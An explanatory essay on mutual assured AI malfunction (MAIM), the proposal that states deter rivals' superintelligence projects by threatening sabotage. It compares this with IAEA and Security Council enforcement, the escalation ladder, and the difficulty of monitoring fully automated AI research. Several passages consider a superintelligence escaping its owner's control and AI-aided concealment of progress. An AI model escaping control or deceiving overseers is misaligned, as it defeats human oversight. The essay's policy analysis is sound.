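# Threats of Sabotage as a Way to Enforce Limits on AI Development

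## Enforcement by an agency and enforcement by threat

Threats of sabotage are one proposed way to enforce limits on the development of artificial intelligence (AI). A state that fears a rival's AI project warns the rival that it will disable the project, by cyberattack or missile strike, if the work goes beyond a certain point. Sabotage here means any hostile act, covert or open, that a state takes to delay or disable a project. The main concern is projects that could lead to superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Other governments might fear that such a system would let its owner dominate them, or that it would escape its owner's control. A project that raises either fear is called a destabilizing AI project.

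The more familiar way to enforce a limit on a dangerous technology is to write a treaty, set up an agency to inspect the parties, and refer violations to the United Nations Security Council. No such agency exists for AI, but the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has inspected nuclear material for decades. Its procedure is an example of what a threat of sabotage would have to replace.

### From inspection to the Security Council

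Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, member states other than the five recognised nuclear powers (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. Each of these non-nuclear states must also conclude a safeguards agreement with the IAEA that lets inspectors check that its nuclear material stays in peaceful use.

Under the IAEA Statute, the agency's founding document, inspectors have access "at all times to all places and data" that they need to account for the material, and to the people who handle it. The extent of this right in each country depends on the agreement that country has signed. Many states have also accepted an additional protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to more locations. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026)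 gives the agency's figures for 2025: nearly 3,000 field verifications across 191 states, nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras, and more than 24,000 verified seals, which show whether someone has opened a container or moved equipment. The agency also bought more than 2,800 commercial satellite images.

The IAEA's work yields less certainty than one might expect from its scale. For 2024, it could conclude for 75 states that all their nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. For another 92 states with comprehensive safeguards agreements, it could conclude this only for the material they had declared. Checking declared material is now fairly routine, but ruling out a hidden programme takes much more access and often years of evaluation.

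When inspectors find a violation, they report it to the agency's Director General, who passes the report to the Board of Governors, a body of 35 member governments. The Board decides by a simple majority of those present and voting. Its formal judgement that a state has broken its obligations is called a finding of non-compliance.

The IAEA has no agreed definition of non-compliance. *IAEA safeguards* (Carlson, 2022) interprets it as a material breach, meaning a violation of something essential to the agreement's purpose. The clearest example is diversion, the use of nuclear material for weapons. The diplomats who negotiated the model safeguards agreement around 1970 saw that inspectors would rarely catch a state with a finished bomb, so they chose a standard of proof that doesn't require it. The Board may act if the agency is "not able to verify that there has been no diversion". Carlson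 also considers a refusal to cooperate sufficient grounds for a finding of non-compliance, so a state cannot avoid one by shutting inspectors out.

The accused state has some protection too. The Board must give it every reasonable opportunity to supply reassurance, and suspicion alone is not enough. Carlson reads the standard as requiring evidence that diversion is more likely than not. In the cases of South Korea (2004) and Egypt (2005 to 2008), both states had failed to declare nuclear material or activities. The Board judged the breaches very serious but did not find non-compliance, and Carlson points to poor training and weak regulators in both countries. He counts only six cases of non-compliance up to 2022: Iraq (1991), Romania (1992), North Korea (1993), Libya (2004), Iran (2006) and Syria (2011).

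After finding a state in non-compliance, the Board must report the case to the Security Council, but the Statute sets no deadline. The Board found Iran in non-compliance in June 2025 and reported it only in September 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.N. nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the U.N. Security Council* (2026). The agency's own penalties are mild. It can cut off technical assistance, ask for the return of materials that it or its members supplied, and suspend the state's membership privileges. A state that wants a bomb badly enough to cheat will probably accept all of these penalties.

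The Security Council has much stronger powers. Under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, its fifteen members can determine that a situation threatens the peace, and every UN member has agreed to carry out the Council's decisions. Article 41 covers measures short of force, such as breaking off trade, transport links and diplomatic relations. If the Council considers those inadequate, Article 42 allows it to act "by air, sea, or land forces". The UN has no standing army, so the Council depends on governments willing to send their own troops.

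### The veto

A Security Council decision under Chapter VII needs nine votes out of fifteen and fails if any of the five permanent members votes against it. These are the same five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers. The Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Council votes on peaceful settlement under Chapter VI, but not when it votes under Chapter VII, so a permanent member can block sanctions or force against itself.

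Permanent members use this power, and not only on major matters. In April 2026, according to UN News' *Security Council* (2026), China and Russia vetoed a draft resolution on the safety of shipping in the Strait of Hormuz that eleven members had backed. The draft would only have "strongly encouraged" states to coordinate their defensive efforts.

A veto can also end monitoring. On 28 March 2024 Russia alone voted against renewing the panel of experts that tracked how states applied the UN sanctions on North Korea; China abstained, and the panel's mandate ran out at the end of April, according to CSIS's *Russia's Veto* (2024). In a joint statement quoted in Arms Control Today's *Russia Ends North Korean Sanctions Panel*, France, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States accused Russia of closing the panel to keep it from reporting on Russian violations. The accusation comes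 from Russia's adversaries, but the motive is plausible. Lederer's *Russian veto effectively ends the UN panel that monitors North Korea* reports the Western allegation that Russia was breaking the sanctions to buy North Korean weapons for its war in Ukraine.

The United States and China lead the development of advanced AI, and both are permanent members of the Council. Either could therefore veto any measure against its own AI project, however solid the agency's finding.

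The nuclear system has never had to face this problem directly, because none of the six states on Carlson's list is a permanent member of the Security Council. The agency inspects the five nuclear powers only under voluntary offers and at selected facilities. An AI agency that worked the same way would let the United States and China choose which data centres to open. Other governments could still respond to a finding against either country with their own sanctions, but the finding would not carry the Council's authority.

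### How deterrence works

A state can threaten sabotage without anyone else's vote, which is much of the idea's appeal. The best-known version is mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), which the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang proposed in March 2025. Like nuclear strategy, the proposal relies on deterrence, which means persuading someone not to do something by making it less attractive.

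*Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), breaks deterrence down into conditions, drawing on the work of the strategist Michael Mazarr. MIRI is a nonprofit that wants an international halt to frontier AI development, and the essay is critical of MAIM. But the essay's general account of deterrence is fairly standard, and its example is the American effort to dissuade China from invading Taiwan.

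Deterrence starts with a red line, the act that will bring a response. For Taiwan, it is the start of a large-scale attack. A good red line is an act the rival must commit to get what it wants, and China can hardly conquer Taiwan by force without attacking it. The threatening state must also be able to see when the rival crosses the line, and the rival must know roughly where the line is. An invasion fleet is hard to hide. Smaller steps are harder to deter, because a rival can advance through a series of them, each not quite enough to justify a war, a tactic strategists call salami slicing.

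The threatening state then needs the capability to carry out its threat and the will to do so despite the harm to itself. The United States has ships, aircraft and submarines that could fight for Taiwan, but it is much less certain that an American president would risk war with a nuclear power over the island. Washington keeps its intentions vague on purpose, under a policy known as strategic ambiguity. A threat is credible when the other side, here Beijing, believes in both the capability and the will, so a government that fully intends to act can still fail to deter a rival that thinks it is bluffing.

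Even a credible threat of sabotage can fail if the other side hopes to gain a lot by breaking the limits. The threat deters only if the other side weighs losses against gains and expects the losses to be larger.

For a threat to work, the threatened state must also believe that it will escape punishment if it holds back. MIRI mentions this condition, called assurance, only in passing. Successive American governments, for example, have told Beijing that they do not support formal independence for Taiwan. If Chinese leaders came to think that the island would become formally independent whatever they did, they would gain nothing from restraint. Similarly, a government that expects an attack on its data centres even if it stays short of the red line has little reason to hold back, and perhaps a reason to hurry.

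Threats also differ in how they deter. Deterrence by denial makes the act likely to fail, as when Taiwan is armed with missiles that could sink an invasion fleet. Deterrence by punishment threatens harm elsewhere, such as sweeping economic sanctions after a successful invasion, so that the attacker ends up worse off even if the act succeeds. MIRI notes that strategists often consider denial more stable and less likely to lead to escalation, provided that it comes close to guaranteeing failure.

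Sabotaging an AI project counts as denial because it strikes the project itself, while attacking a rival's other assets would be punishment. But Taiwan would fire its missiles only if China attacked, whereas a state that uses sabotage to deny a rival an AI system has to strike first, on the rival's territory, against people who have not fired at anyone. Denial's reputation for stability comes largely from defensive cases like Taiwan's and may not carry over to sabotage.

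Enforcement by threat also differs from the nuclear system in that a single state does every job. In the nuclear system, IAEA inspectors gather the evidence, the agency's board of governments judges it under a known standard after hearing the accused state, and the UN Security Council decides on the response. A state that threatens sabotage watches its rival through spies, satellites and other sensors, and decides on its own what the evidence shows and when to act. It can act faster, and a rival can't veto its decision. But the rival has no hearing at which to explain an ambiguous project, and third countries must rely on the attacker's claim that the target was dangerous.

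### Why AI projects look open to attack

None of this would matter much if a state could build advanced AI in a small, hidden facility, but at present it cannot. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda also from MIRI, Barnett and Scher (2025) judge that rivals can probably both see and sabotage AI projects today, because training a frontier model takes many thousands of advanced chips.

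Developers build a model during training by running huge amounts of data through it and adjusting its internal numbers after each batch. The chips share this calculation and must keep exchanging results, so developers prefer to place them close together, in one very large data centre or a few linked ones. Such a data centre cannot be moved, draws power on the scale of heavy industry, needs a cooling plant of matching size, and is visible to satellites during construction. An attacker could stop it without reaching the chips by disabling its transformers or cooling, and it would stay unusable until someone repaired them.

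Replacing the chips would be harder than repairing the power supply. Only a few companies design the leading AI chips. One manufacturer, TSMC of Taiwan, makes most of them, using lithography machines from a single Dutch supplier, ASML. A state that lost a large data centre would have to buy from these firms again, perhaps in competition with the rival that had destroyed it.

A large training run can last for weeks or months, which also gives a rival time to notice it, argue about it and act. But developers save copies of a model as they train it, and MIRI points out that they can go back to the last good copy after an attack on the training process, so the attacker gains little more than a delay. Physical attacks are also less effective when the hardware is spread across many sites and operators, because the owners would probably notice the first losses and protect the rest, if only by switching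 machines off. Once training is over, the owner can copy the finished model's files to other sites.

Barnett and Scher expect that the present exposure to sabotage may not last. It could end if developers learn to train across many scattered sites, or to reach the same results with far fewer chips. The case for enforcement by threat therefore depends on today's hardware, whereas the veto will stay in the Charter unless its five holders agree to change it.

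For limits on AI, this leaves the question of whether threats of sabotage can replace an agency's findings and the UN Security Council's measures when the state that breaks the limit holds a veto. It also leaves the question of whether threats and an agency can operate together, given that inspectors need a state's cooperation and the UN Charter forbids the threat or use of force against it.

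## The 2025 proposal: mutual assured AI malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that great powers would be too frightened of a rival's superintelligence to let it be built, so any government that tries to build one should expect another to disable the project first. This form of deterrence, called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), is one of three parts of their strategy. The other two are nonproliferation, which means keeping dangerous AI capabilities away from terrorists and reckless regimes, and competitiveness, which includes making AI chips at home and bringing AI into the armed forces.

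### The argument, premise by premise

The argument begins with the claim that a state that builds a superintelligence will either keep control of it and be able to use it against rivals, or lose control of it and endanger everyone, itself included. Rival governments have reason for alarm in either case, so they don't need to predict which will happen.

The danger from a controlled superintelligence is mostly military. Nuclear powers deter one another because each expects some of its missiles to survive a surprise attack and hit back, an ability known as second strike. In Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja's *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (2025), an episode of the Lawfare podcast, Hendrycks says advanced AI could take that ability away, for example by producing a missile defence good enough to stop the surviving missiles or a way to track nuclear submarines.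 Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to MAIM's critics, emphasise pace more than any single weapon. A state with the only superhuman scientists and engineers would keep producing breakthroughs faster than anyone could answer them. They write that Russia, for example, would take no comfort from American assurances of peaceful use.

They think the most likely route to losing control is an intelligence recursion, meaning fully autonomous AI research in which many AI systems design their successors. On the podcast, Hendrycks gives the example of a company with about 200 researchers that suddenly has 100,000 world-class AI researchers working around the clock at 100 times human speed. People could check very little of that work. Hendrycks and Khoja add that even the builder's allies would object, since an escaped system would threaten them too. The proposal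 therefore mainly aims to deter a recursion, though outsiders may not be able to see one starting.

Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that one state could pull decisively ahead, because American and Chinese AI are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion could turn a lead of a few months into one that nobody can close. I think that is right if the recursion is fast, but for MAIM to work, it must also be slow enough for rivals to interfere. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections allow months to years between the start of a recursion and superintelligence, which is roughly the range MAIM requires.

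The next premise is that states will act before the rival finishes. In a June 2025 keynote reported by Fortune (2025), Schmidt imagined a competitor about six months behind the United States. If progress accelerates steeply past a certain level, even a gap that small will be impossible to close, and Schmidt thinks the competitor would then have to consider bombing the leader's data centres.

Critics doubt that governments have this much foresight. Wildeford, Delaney and David Abecassis of MIRI argue that powerful states might not grasp the stakes in time to consider aggressive measures. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that intelligence agencies need little excuse to spy on a rival's AI work, or military hackers to prepare attacks on its data centres, because this is their job even when the stakes are low. This adequately explains why states would prepare to attack, but the decision to attack belongs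 to political leaders, who have to be convinced that the danger is real and worth a crisis. An agency's routine planning is little evidence of what those leaders would do.

The last premise is that AI projects are easy to disrupt. They depend on large, visible data centres and a few chip suppliers, and Hendrycks and Khoja add that most AI companies have poor security. A developer could try to fix these weaknesses, but the work would take years and use money and effort that could otherwise go to AI itself. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang make a similar point about putting data centres underground, which would add years to construction and still leave them open to cyberattack.

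The authors conclude from these premises that any state bidding for AI dominance must expect its project to fail, since one capable rival that judges the risk unacceptable is enough to stop it. They claim that this stabilizes relations between the powers "without lengthy treaty negotiations", because governments need only recognise the position they are in. Hendrycks said on the podcast that he expects most of the risk reduction to come from dealings among the United States, China and Russia, and not necessarily through the UN.

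### Why the authors reject a moratorium and a "Manhattan Project"

MAIM is also meant as an alternative to other plans, including a voluntary moratorium in which the major powers would stop developing AI, either now or once tests reveal a dangerous ability such as advanced hacking. Hendrycks and colleagues consider this unrealistic because armed forces want those abilities. They add that under a treaty without verification, each side would suspect the other of secret work, and that states will break their promises if nobody threatens force.

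This objection applies only to an unenforced halt. Hendrycks and Khoja write in their reply that wary rivals would be unlikely to accept a voluntary halt without some way to detect and stop violations, which they think the tools of deterrence could provide. On this point they are closer to MIRI, which wants an international halt, than their dispute with it suggests.

The opposite plan is a "Manhattan Project" for AI, named after the American programme that built the atomic bomb. The government would gather chips and leading researchers into one national effort, reach superintelligence first, and use the resulting monopoly to set terms for everyone else. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a version of this plan in 2024.

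Hendrycks and colleagues think such a project would invite the attack that MAIM predicts, because China would not wait to receive American orders or to find out whether the Americans could control what they had built. Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that the project could not stay secret, since satellites would see a giant data centre in the desert and people would notice if several hundred top researchers disappeared. He also thought the American lead had become too small to rely on. An AI project today would have rivals able to sabotage it, whereas the original Manhattan Project had no rival close enough to stop it. The Soviet Union learned of that project through spies but could do little except speed up its own work.

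### The escalation ladder

*Superintelligence Strategy* describes the threat behind MAIM as an escalation ladder, an ordered list of responses that starts with quiet measures and ends in war.

The first step is spying. It does no damage, but a government needs it to tell whether a project is dangerous and where it is vulnerable. Hendrycks has called American AI development "basically an open book" to China, so by his account China is already spying on it or easily could.

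The next step is covert sabotage, in which the attacker secretly spoils the work so that it runs late or yields disappointing results. The paper compares it to Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges. Because the owner may blame its own engineers, the risk of retaliation is low, but covert sabotage is also a poor warning.

The next step is an open cyberattack, in which the attacker disrupts the project or the services it depends on and accepts that the owner will notice. The damage may be no worse than at the previous step, but the owner now knows that some rival is willing to interfere, and the owner's government comes under pressure to respond.

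Above this are kinetic attacks, which use physical force such as missiles or bombs. Hendrycks and colleagues say some leaders might consider them if everything else failed, but that they are probably unnecessary. On the podcast, Hendrycks called them "pretty needless" because the lower rungs should be enough. In his keynote three months later, Schmidt went straight to bombing, which suggests the authors don't all picture the ladder the same way, or at least that Schmidt chose its more dramatic end for an audience.

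At the top rung, a state might threaten its rival's assets outside AI or escalate along the existing ladders for conventional and nuclear war. These threats deter by punishment, while the lower rungs deter by denial.

The ladder is a means of communication as well as a list of options. Hendrycks and Khoja imagine a state that keeps pursuing superintelligence despite warnings. Its rivals would respond with increasingly strong measures, each showing that they were willing to go further. If the state then shielded its project and refused to talk, its rivals would have good evidence of hostile intent before they considered anything drastic. This assumes that they have time to escalate gradually. A government that learned of a recursion only when it was well under way might feel that it had to start near the top of the ladder.

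TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* reports on a September 2026 paper by Jacob Stokes, a national security official in the Obama administration, about what Washington should do if China were about to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that matches human reasoning. Like MAIM, the paper puts sabotage and cyberattack before bombing, which Stokes calls the most dangerous option. Stokes is advising only the United States, however, while MAIM is mutual, so China would have the same option against American projects.

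### Keeping the standoff stable

Hendrycks and colleagues think states will have to work to keep the standoff stable. They compare it to nuclear deterrence, which the United States and the Soviet Union maintained with hotlines, inspections and treaties, and they list measures that would make it less likely to end in war.

The simplest measure is for governments to tell one another which activities would bring which responses. The victim of a limited cyberattack would then be less likely to mistake it for the start of a war, and a state planning an AI project could see in advance what responses it would provoke.

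Deterrence works only on a government that weighs its losses and wants to survive, so the authors also want controls on chip smuggling to keep terrorists and reckless regimes from running destabilizing projects. Hendrycks argued on the podcast that Washington and Beijing share this interest, since neither gains when such groups acquire AI systems that can help with bioweapons. He noted that advanced AI chips cost $30,000 or more each, so governments can refuse to sell them to such buyers and track where the rest go. Tracking should also help with rivals, because they could use smuggled chips for a secret project.

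*Superintelligence Strategy* also recommends that states build large AI data centres far from cities. Hendrycks takes the idea from "city avoidance", the Cold War notion of aiming nuclear weapons at military bases instead of population centres. If a data centre shares a power plant with a city, an attack on the plant also cuts off homes and hospitals, and the victim's government will find it much harder to stay calm. An attacker could stop a project at a remote site while harming few other people. The remote site would also be easier to attack, which is partly the aim.

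A data centre's location doesn't settle whether it is a fair target. Most AI work is ordinary business, and *Superintelligence Strategy* calls on governments to distinguish acceptable uses from destabilizing projects, so that nobody attacks a data centre for running something like a shopping assistant. Hendrycks thinks the great powers should keep competing in robotics, drones and chip manufacturing. He also doesn't think that every dangerous ability should be met with sabotage. Skill in virology, for example, gives the powers a reason to cooperate against terrorists, and he doubts that it would lead them to attack each other. The distinction is hard to apply because the same chips can serve customers one day and run automated research the next, with no visible change from outside the building.

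Governments would let AI systems inspect a project and report whether it follows the rules, without showing its code or secrets to a rival's inspectors. Both sides would have to trust the AI inspector, but each would suspect the other of tampering with it. Hendrycks and Khoja describe later technical work on such verification as early but promising. They think verification could eventually supplement spying and sabotage.

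The most far-reaching proposal is for governments to share off-switches that could halt dangerous projects without an attack. If any one government could use a switch alone, it could shut down a harmless project because of a false alarm or out of spite. If all of them had to agree, the government that owned the dangerous project could block the shutdown, much as a permanent member of the UN Security Council can veto action against itself.

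The authors also ask states not to shield AI projects so heavily that rivals can no longer threaten them, much as the superpowers limited missile defences in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972.

A government can adopt a few of these measures by itself, such as announcing its own escalation ladder or building data centers in remote places. Inspections and shared off-switches require agreement, and probably a long negotiation. Hendrycks and Khoja accept this, writing that "more minimal forms of MAIM do not require new treaties", while the more stable forms include verification and enforcement. The claim that MAIM works without lengthy negotiations therefore applies to the bare standoff, which they regard as the dangerous version. Without cooperative measures, they argue, escalation between rational states is unavoidable.

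### A forecast and a recommendation

MAIM is both a description and a recommendation. Hendrycks and colleagues call it the default regime, claiming that the great powers are in this position whether they like it or not. They also argue that governments should accept and maintain it because the alternatives are worse. A reader could believe the first claim and still think that states should try to escape the standoff as soon as they can.

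IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney's review of the debate, breaks the descriptive claim about artificial superintelligence (ASI) into three steps. The steps are that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops ASI, that China will therefore attack American projects, and that the United States will then back down to avoid a third world war. If all three hold, the United States will not build ASI alone. The normative conclusion is that the safest likely path is for both countries to advance slowly together, each under the threat of sabotage, and that people of goodwill should try to bring this about. Delaney thinks several critics have confused the descriptive conclusion with the normative one.

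His version shows more clearly than the original that sabotage has to change the American government's decisions as well as damage American data centres. A president might instead choose to rebuild and retaliate. Whether the threat would restrain a determined state is a large question in itself.

The forecast rests on an argument about incentives. In March 2025, Hendrycks told Frazier that he was describing where the world might be later and that China wasn't currently talking in these terms. He expected leaders to come round as AI became more prominent. "Default" therefore means the situation he expects to arise, not present policy. A reader commenting on the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* passed on a good objection from the writer Robert Wright, that on current projections a rational adversary should already be sabotaging American projects. The lack of any obvious campaign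 may mean that governments don't yet believe in superintelligence, that covert sabotage is hard to see from outside, or that governments rate their chances of catching up higher than the authors do.

Iskander Rehman of the research organisation RAND and his colleagues warn that a state might misread a rival's progress and attack too early, and they call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that an attempt at total dominance is the coercive act and that threatening to stop it is self-defence. They say the danger of early or mistaken attacks comes from the race to superintelligence and would exist even if nobody had written about MAIM.

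That reply depends on the forecast being right. If states are going to threaten each other's AI projects anyway, rules and warnings can only help. But if governments would otherwise have paid little attention, or preferred to negotiate, urging them to prepare sabotage could create some of the danger that the rules are meant to contain. I don't think the published arguments settle this. The authors disclaim any call for action now, saying in the paper's questions and answers that they are "not advocating attacks".

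Their later advocacy has emphasised the normative side more. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, whose advocacy arm, the CAIS Action Fund, has urged policymakers to implement the strategy. The September 2025 reply, which Hendrycks wrote with his colleague Adam Khoja, is the fullest defence so far, and Khoja has said that it may argue the case better than the original paper. It appeared in AI Frontiers, a publication that Hendrycks edits and his centre funds. As of September 2026, it is his only essay there devoted to MAIM.

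### How MAIM differs from mutual assured destruction

The name alludes to mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which two nuclear powers can each destroy the other even after suffering a first strike, so neither attacks. Hendrycks has said that he uses the acronym largely for the allusion. Both arrangements depend on rivals who are vulnerable to each other and know it, but they differ in most other ways.

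MAD and MAIM differ mainly in when the threatened act takes place. Under MAD, a state threatens to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Under MAIM, it threatens to disable a rival's project before the project can do any harm. Hendrycks and Khoja call this preemption and compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. The term is generous, because in international law it usually refers to stopping an attack that is about to happen. Striking a capability that a rival may misuse later is called preventive force, which is much harder to justify. Hendrycks and Khoja say that a rival's superintelligence would be an imminent threat to survival, so they consider a strike against it preemptive as well.

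The difference in timing also affects the need for attribution, which means finding out who carried out an attack. A state must do this before it can retaliate, but it is often slow and uncertain after a cyberattack. Wildeford and Delaney had counted this difficulty against MAIM. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM doesn't depend on attribution, because a government that expects its project to fail has a reason not to start it, whoever would cause the failure, and the saboteur doesn't need to claim responsibility.

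This seems right about the basic deterrent effect but is less convincing about the escalation ladder. Hendrycks and Khoja also say that early, limited attacks can tell a rival that it has crossed a line, but an attack is unlikely to do that if the victim takes it for a technical fault or blames the wrong country. The victim must also believe that the attacks will end if it stops, and only an identified attacker can promise that. States can therefore damage a rival's project without attribution, but they need something close to it to bargain.

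MAD and MAIM also differ in what happens when they fail. A single nuclear exchange would end MAD and perhaps the countries involved, whereas MAIM can survive an attack, and the milder steps on its escalation ladder are meant to be used. Each failure would be far less terrible, but governments might get used to sabotaging one another, with some chance each time that the response gets out of hand.

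Several critics have argued that MAIM lacks the conditions that made MAD work, such as overwhelming arsenals and forces that can survive a first strike. Hendrycks and Khoja find this criticism unhelpful, partly because MAD held even when its assumptions didn't fully hold, and partly because a system of preemption shouldn't have to meet the standards of retaliation. I agree with the second point, but it also means they can't draw much support for MAIM's stability from the long record of nuclear peace.

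### How the authors expect the standoff to end

Hendrycks and Khoja hope that MAIM will buy time by holding back destabilizing projects, and the conflict they would cause, "for some years", until states can move to a form of deterrence that they can verify. Spying and the threat of sabotage would come first. In their view, the threat makes an agreement possible because it gives governments tired of guessing a reason to accept inspections, which they would otherwise be slow to set up.

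The conclusion to *Superintelligence Strategy* does allow for a recursion in the final stage, once AI has made countries richer and relations between the powers have eased. States could then carry it out slowly under multilateral supervision, with little tolerance for risk and a negotiated sharing of the benefits, and so arrive at superintelligence together. Hendrycks also said on the podcast that states would block an intelligence explosion unless it took place under more agreeable conditions, such as clear benefit-sharing, and that this would come much later.

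This plan addresses both halves of the original dilemma. Going slowly under supervision lowers the chance of losing control, and sharing the results prevents any single state from using its control against the others. But the participants would have to agree on how slowly to proceed, who inspects the work and who can stop it, and they would have to keep to the agreement as the systems became more valuable. A state that left halfway through would take with it much of what the group had learned. The threat of sabotage would presumably have to stay in place until the end, and it would have to work against a rival much closer to superintelligence than any state is today.

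## Fully automated AI research as the red line

A government that threatens sabotage and the rival it threatens both need to know what would trigger an attack. The main trigger Hendrycks and colleagues propose is an intelligence recursion, in which AI research becomes fully autonomous. Their example is 10,000 copies of one AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. Together the copies would match the working hours of a million researchers, but output would probably rise far less because they would all need chips for their experiments. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that even a tenfold speed-up would fit ten years of AI development into one.

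A recursion, meaning fully automated AI research, is an attractive red line because a state could give it up and still use AI for nearly everything else. Hendrycks has also claimed that a recursion would "likely take months and be discernible and disruptable through sabotage".

One difficulty with this red line is deciding what counts as "fully" automated. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research and development (R&D) into choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. AI can take over each stage to a different degree, from suggesting a few hypotheses to doing all of the work. A laboratory where AI did everything except choose the research questions would not be fully automated, and arguably neither would one where the only human involvement was a manager's weekly approval of the plan.

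### Three conditions for a red line

Three of the conditions for deterrence in *Refining MAIM*, a MIRI essay by David Abecassis, concern the red line. The rival must be unable to avoid crossing it, the threatening state must be able to monitor it, and both must know where it is. Abecassis considers the lack of such a line the main flaw in MAIM.

One of Abecassis's objections is that this red line would give rivals too little warning. In nuclear arms control, "breakout" is the time a state would need to get from permitted activities to enough material for a bomb. Inspectors want that time to be long so that governments can react. Abecassis thinks the equivalent time in AI is extremely short. A company whose AI agents write software on their own, which rivals would accept, might soon have a cyberweapon that could disable a nuclear arsenal. If rivals wait until someone deploys automated researchers,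 he writes, they are reacting "as late in the game as one could possibly react".

He also expects salami slicing, in which each new model speeds up AI researchers a little more than the last, so a developer can approach full automation without taking a step that looks like a violation. People with no stake in the dispute over MAIM expect the same pattern. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, an AI policy newsletter essay, predicts that the automation of AI research is unlikely to happen as one recognisable event and that most of it will take place out of public view.

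The red line could be moved back, from using automated researchers to developing a model good enough to do their work, but Abecassis sees several problems with that. One is that abilities tend to arrive together, so a company that only wants a better programming model will probably also get one that is better at AI research. A ban on developing models that are good at AI research would therefore also prohibit the better programming model, although Hendrycks and colleagues want ordinary AI progress to continue.

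Developers also cannot predict how good their next model will be at a particular task, such as finding security holes in software. A model that seems safe when its training ends can become much more capable afterwards, through further training or scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it use tools and work through long tasks. The Chinese developer DeepSeek built such software in August 2026, according to CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve*. A foreign government would have to judge all this from a distance, partly by interpreting what the developers' staff believed.

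Inspections would help, and Hendrycks and colleagues say that the threat of sabotage gives states the leverage to demand them. Abecassis thinks this is circular, because a state can only enforce a line that it can monitor, and it cannot monitor this one without the inspections that the threat is supposed to obtain. To avoid this, a state would have to threaten something else, such as harmless AI projects or assets unrelated to AI. He calls this unprecedented, expects states to resist it as blackmail, and would want any information that a government handed over under such pressure to be scrutinized very closely.

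A state may be able to break this circle by starting with espionage. If its spies saw a recursion well enough to make the threat credible, that could open the way to inspectors, who would then see more. So a lot depends on how much spies can see.

### What spies could see

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold accepts much of the reasoning behind MAIM but thinks the proposal underestimates how hard it will be for the United States and China to see each other's progress.

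He worries about mistakes in both directions. Washington might see China stockpiling advanced chips for a nationwide cloud computing service, wrongly conclude that it was racing ahead, and launch a sabotage campaign. Or American agencies might not notice that a Chinese laboratory had adopted a powerful new model design until it was too late to respond.

Chips and data centres are the easiest things for a foreign intelligence service to observe. Arnold thinks they are unreliable guides to progress, because advances can also come from better algorithms, new model architectures and ways of learning more from less data. An algorithm can consist of a few pages of code and the knowledge of a small team, which satellites cannot detect. His example is DeepSeek's R1 model of January 2025, which cost considerably less than leading American models and needed much less infrastructure. He quotes a report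 in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, that senior officials of both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised.

The example is weaker evidence about fully automated AI research than it seems. American officials failed to foresee how good a cheap model would be, but thousands of automated researchers would need many chips to run on and more for their experiments. A rival could estimate from outside how many automated researchers a site could support, but it could not tell whether the site was running them, since the same chips might be used to answer customers' questions.

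To find out how much of a company's research AI is doing, a rival state would have to get inside the company. Hendrycks and colleagues think this is easy at most AI developers, where an unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone would be enough. Arnold agrees that security at American laboratories is lax, but he thinks American spies have a harder task in China. Leading Chinese firms have close ties to the government and must assist it on request, and the state faces few limits when it hunts for spies. Many of these firms publish their models, which shows outsiders some of what they have achieved but not how much of the work AI did.

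If he is right, China might have a fair idea of how far American companies had automated their research, while the United States would have to guess more about China's. A government that knows it has poor information has a reason to assume the worst. Arnold describes how this could escalate, with each side considering attacking first because it fears that the other will attack once it suspects a breakthrough.

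Speed makes this worse. If a laboratory can make a breakthrough and use it before foreign analysts clearly understand what is happening, a rival state must either wait for better information or attack based on what it knows. AI systems that inspect the laboratory's work might one day help, but Hendrycks and colleagues themselves describe that technology as speculative.

Spying also has problems. An agent who can see a rival's progress can often steal the work too, so the victim cannot tell monitoring from theft. A state that expects to be attacked if it seems too advanced also has a strong incentive to understate its progress. Arnold thinks advanced AI could make such deception particularly effective.

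### The case for an imprecise line

Hendrycks and Khoja dispute the claim that there would be too little time. They credit Abecassis with the view that a recursion could finish in days to weeks, although his essay gives no figure, and counter it with projections of months to years. Oscar Delaney's review of the debate mostly supports them. He expects the early stages to be slow enough for China to notice and thinks a sudden jump would be surprising, given how steady progress has been.

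Even a recursion lasting months could leave a rival little time to respond, however. The rival's government would first have to be convinced that a recursion was under way, which could happen long after it began. If the recursion took six months and analysts needed four to agree that it was happening, two would be left for warnings and gradual escalation. The same delay would matter much less if the recursion took two or three years.

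Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a recursion might be too close to superintelligence to serve as the red line. In that case, they say, inspections could support other lines with wider safety margins. But they would rely on the threat of sabotage to secure those inspections, which leads to the same circularity that Abecassis described.

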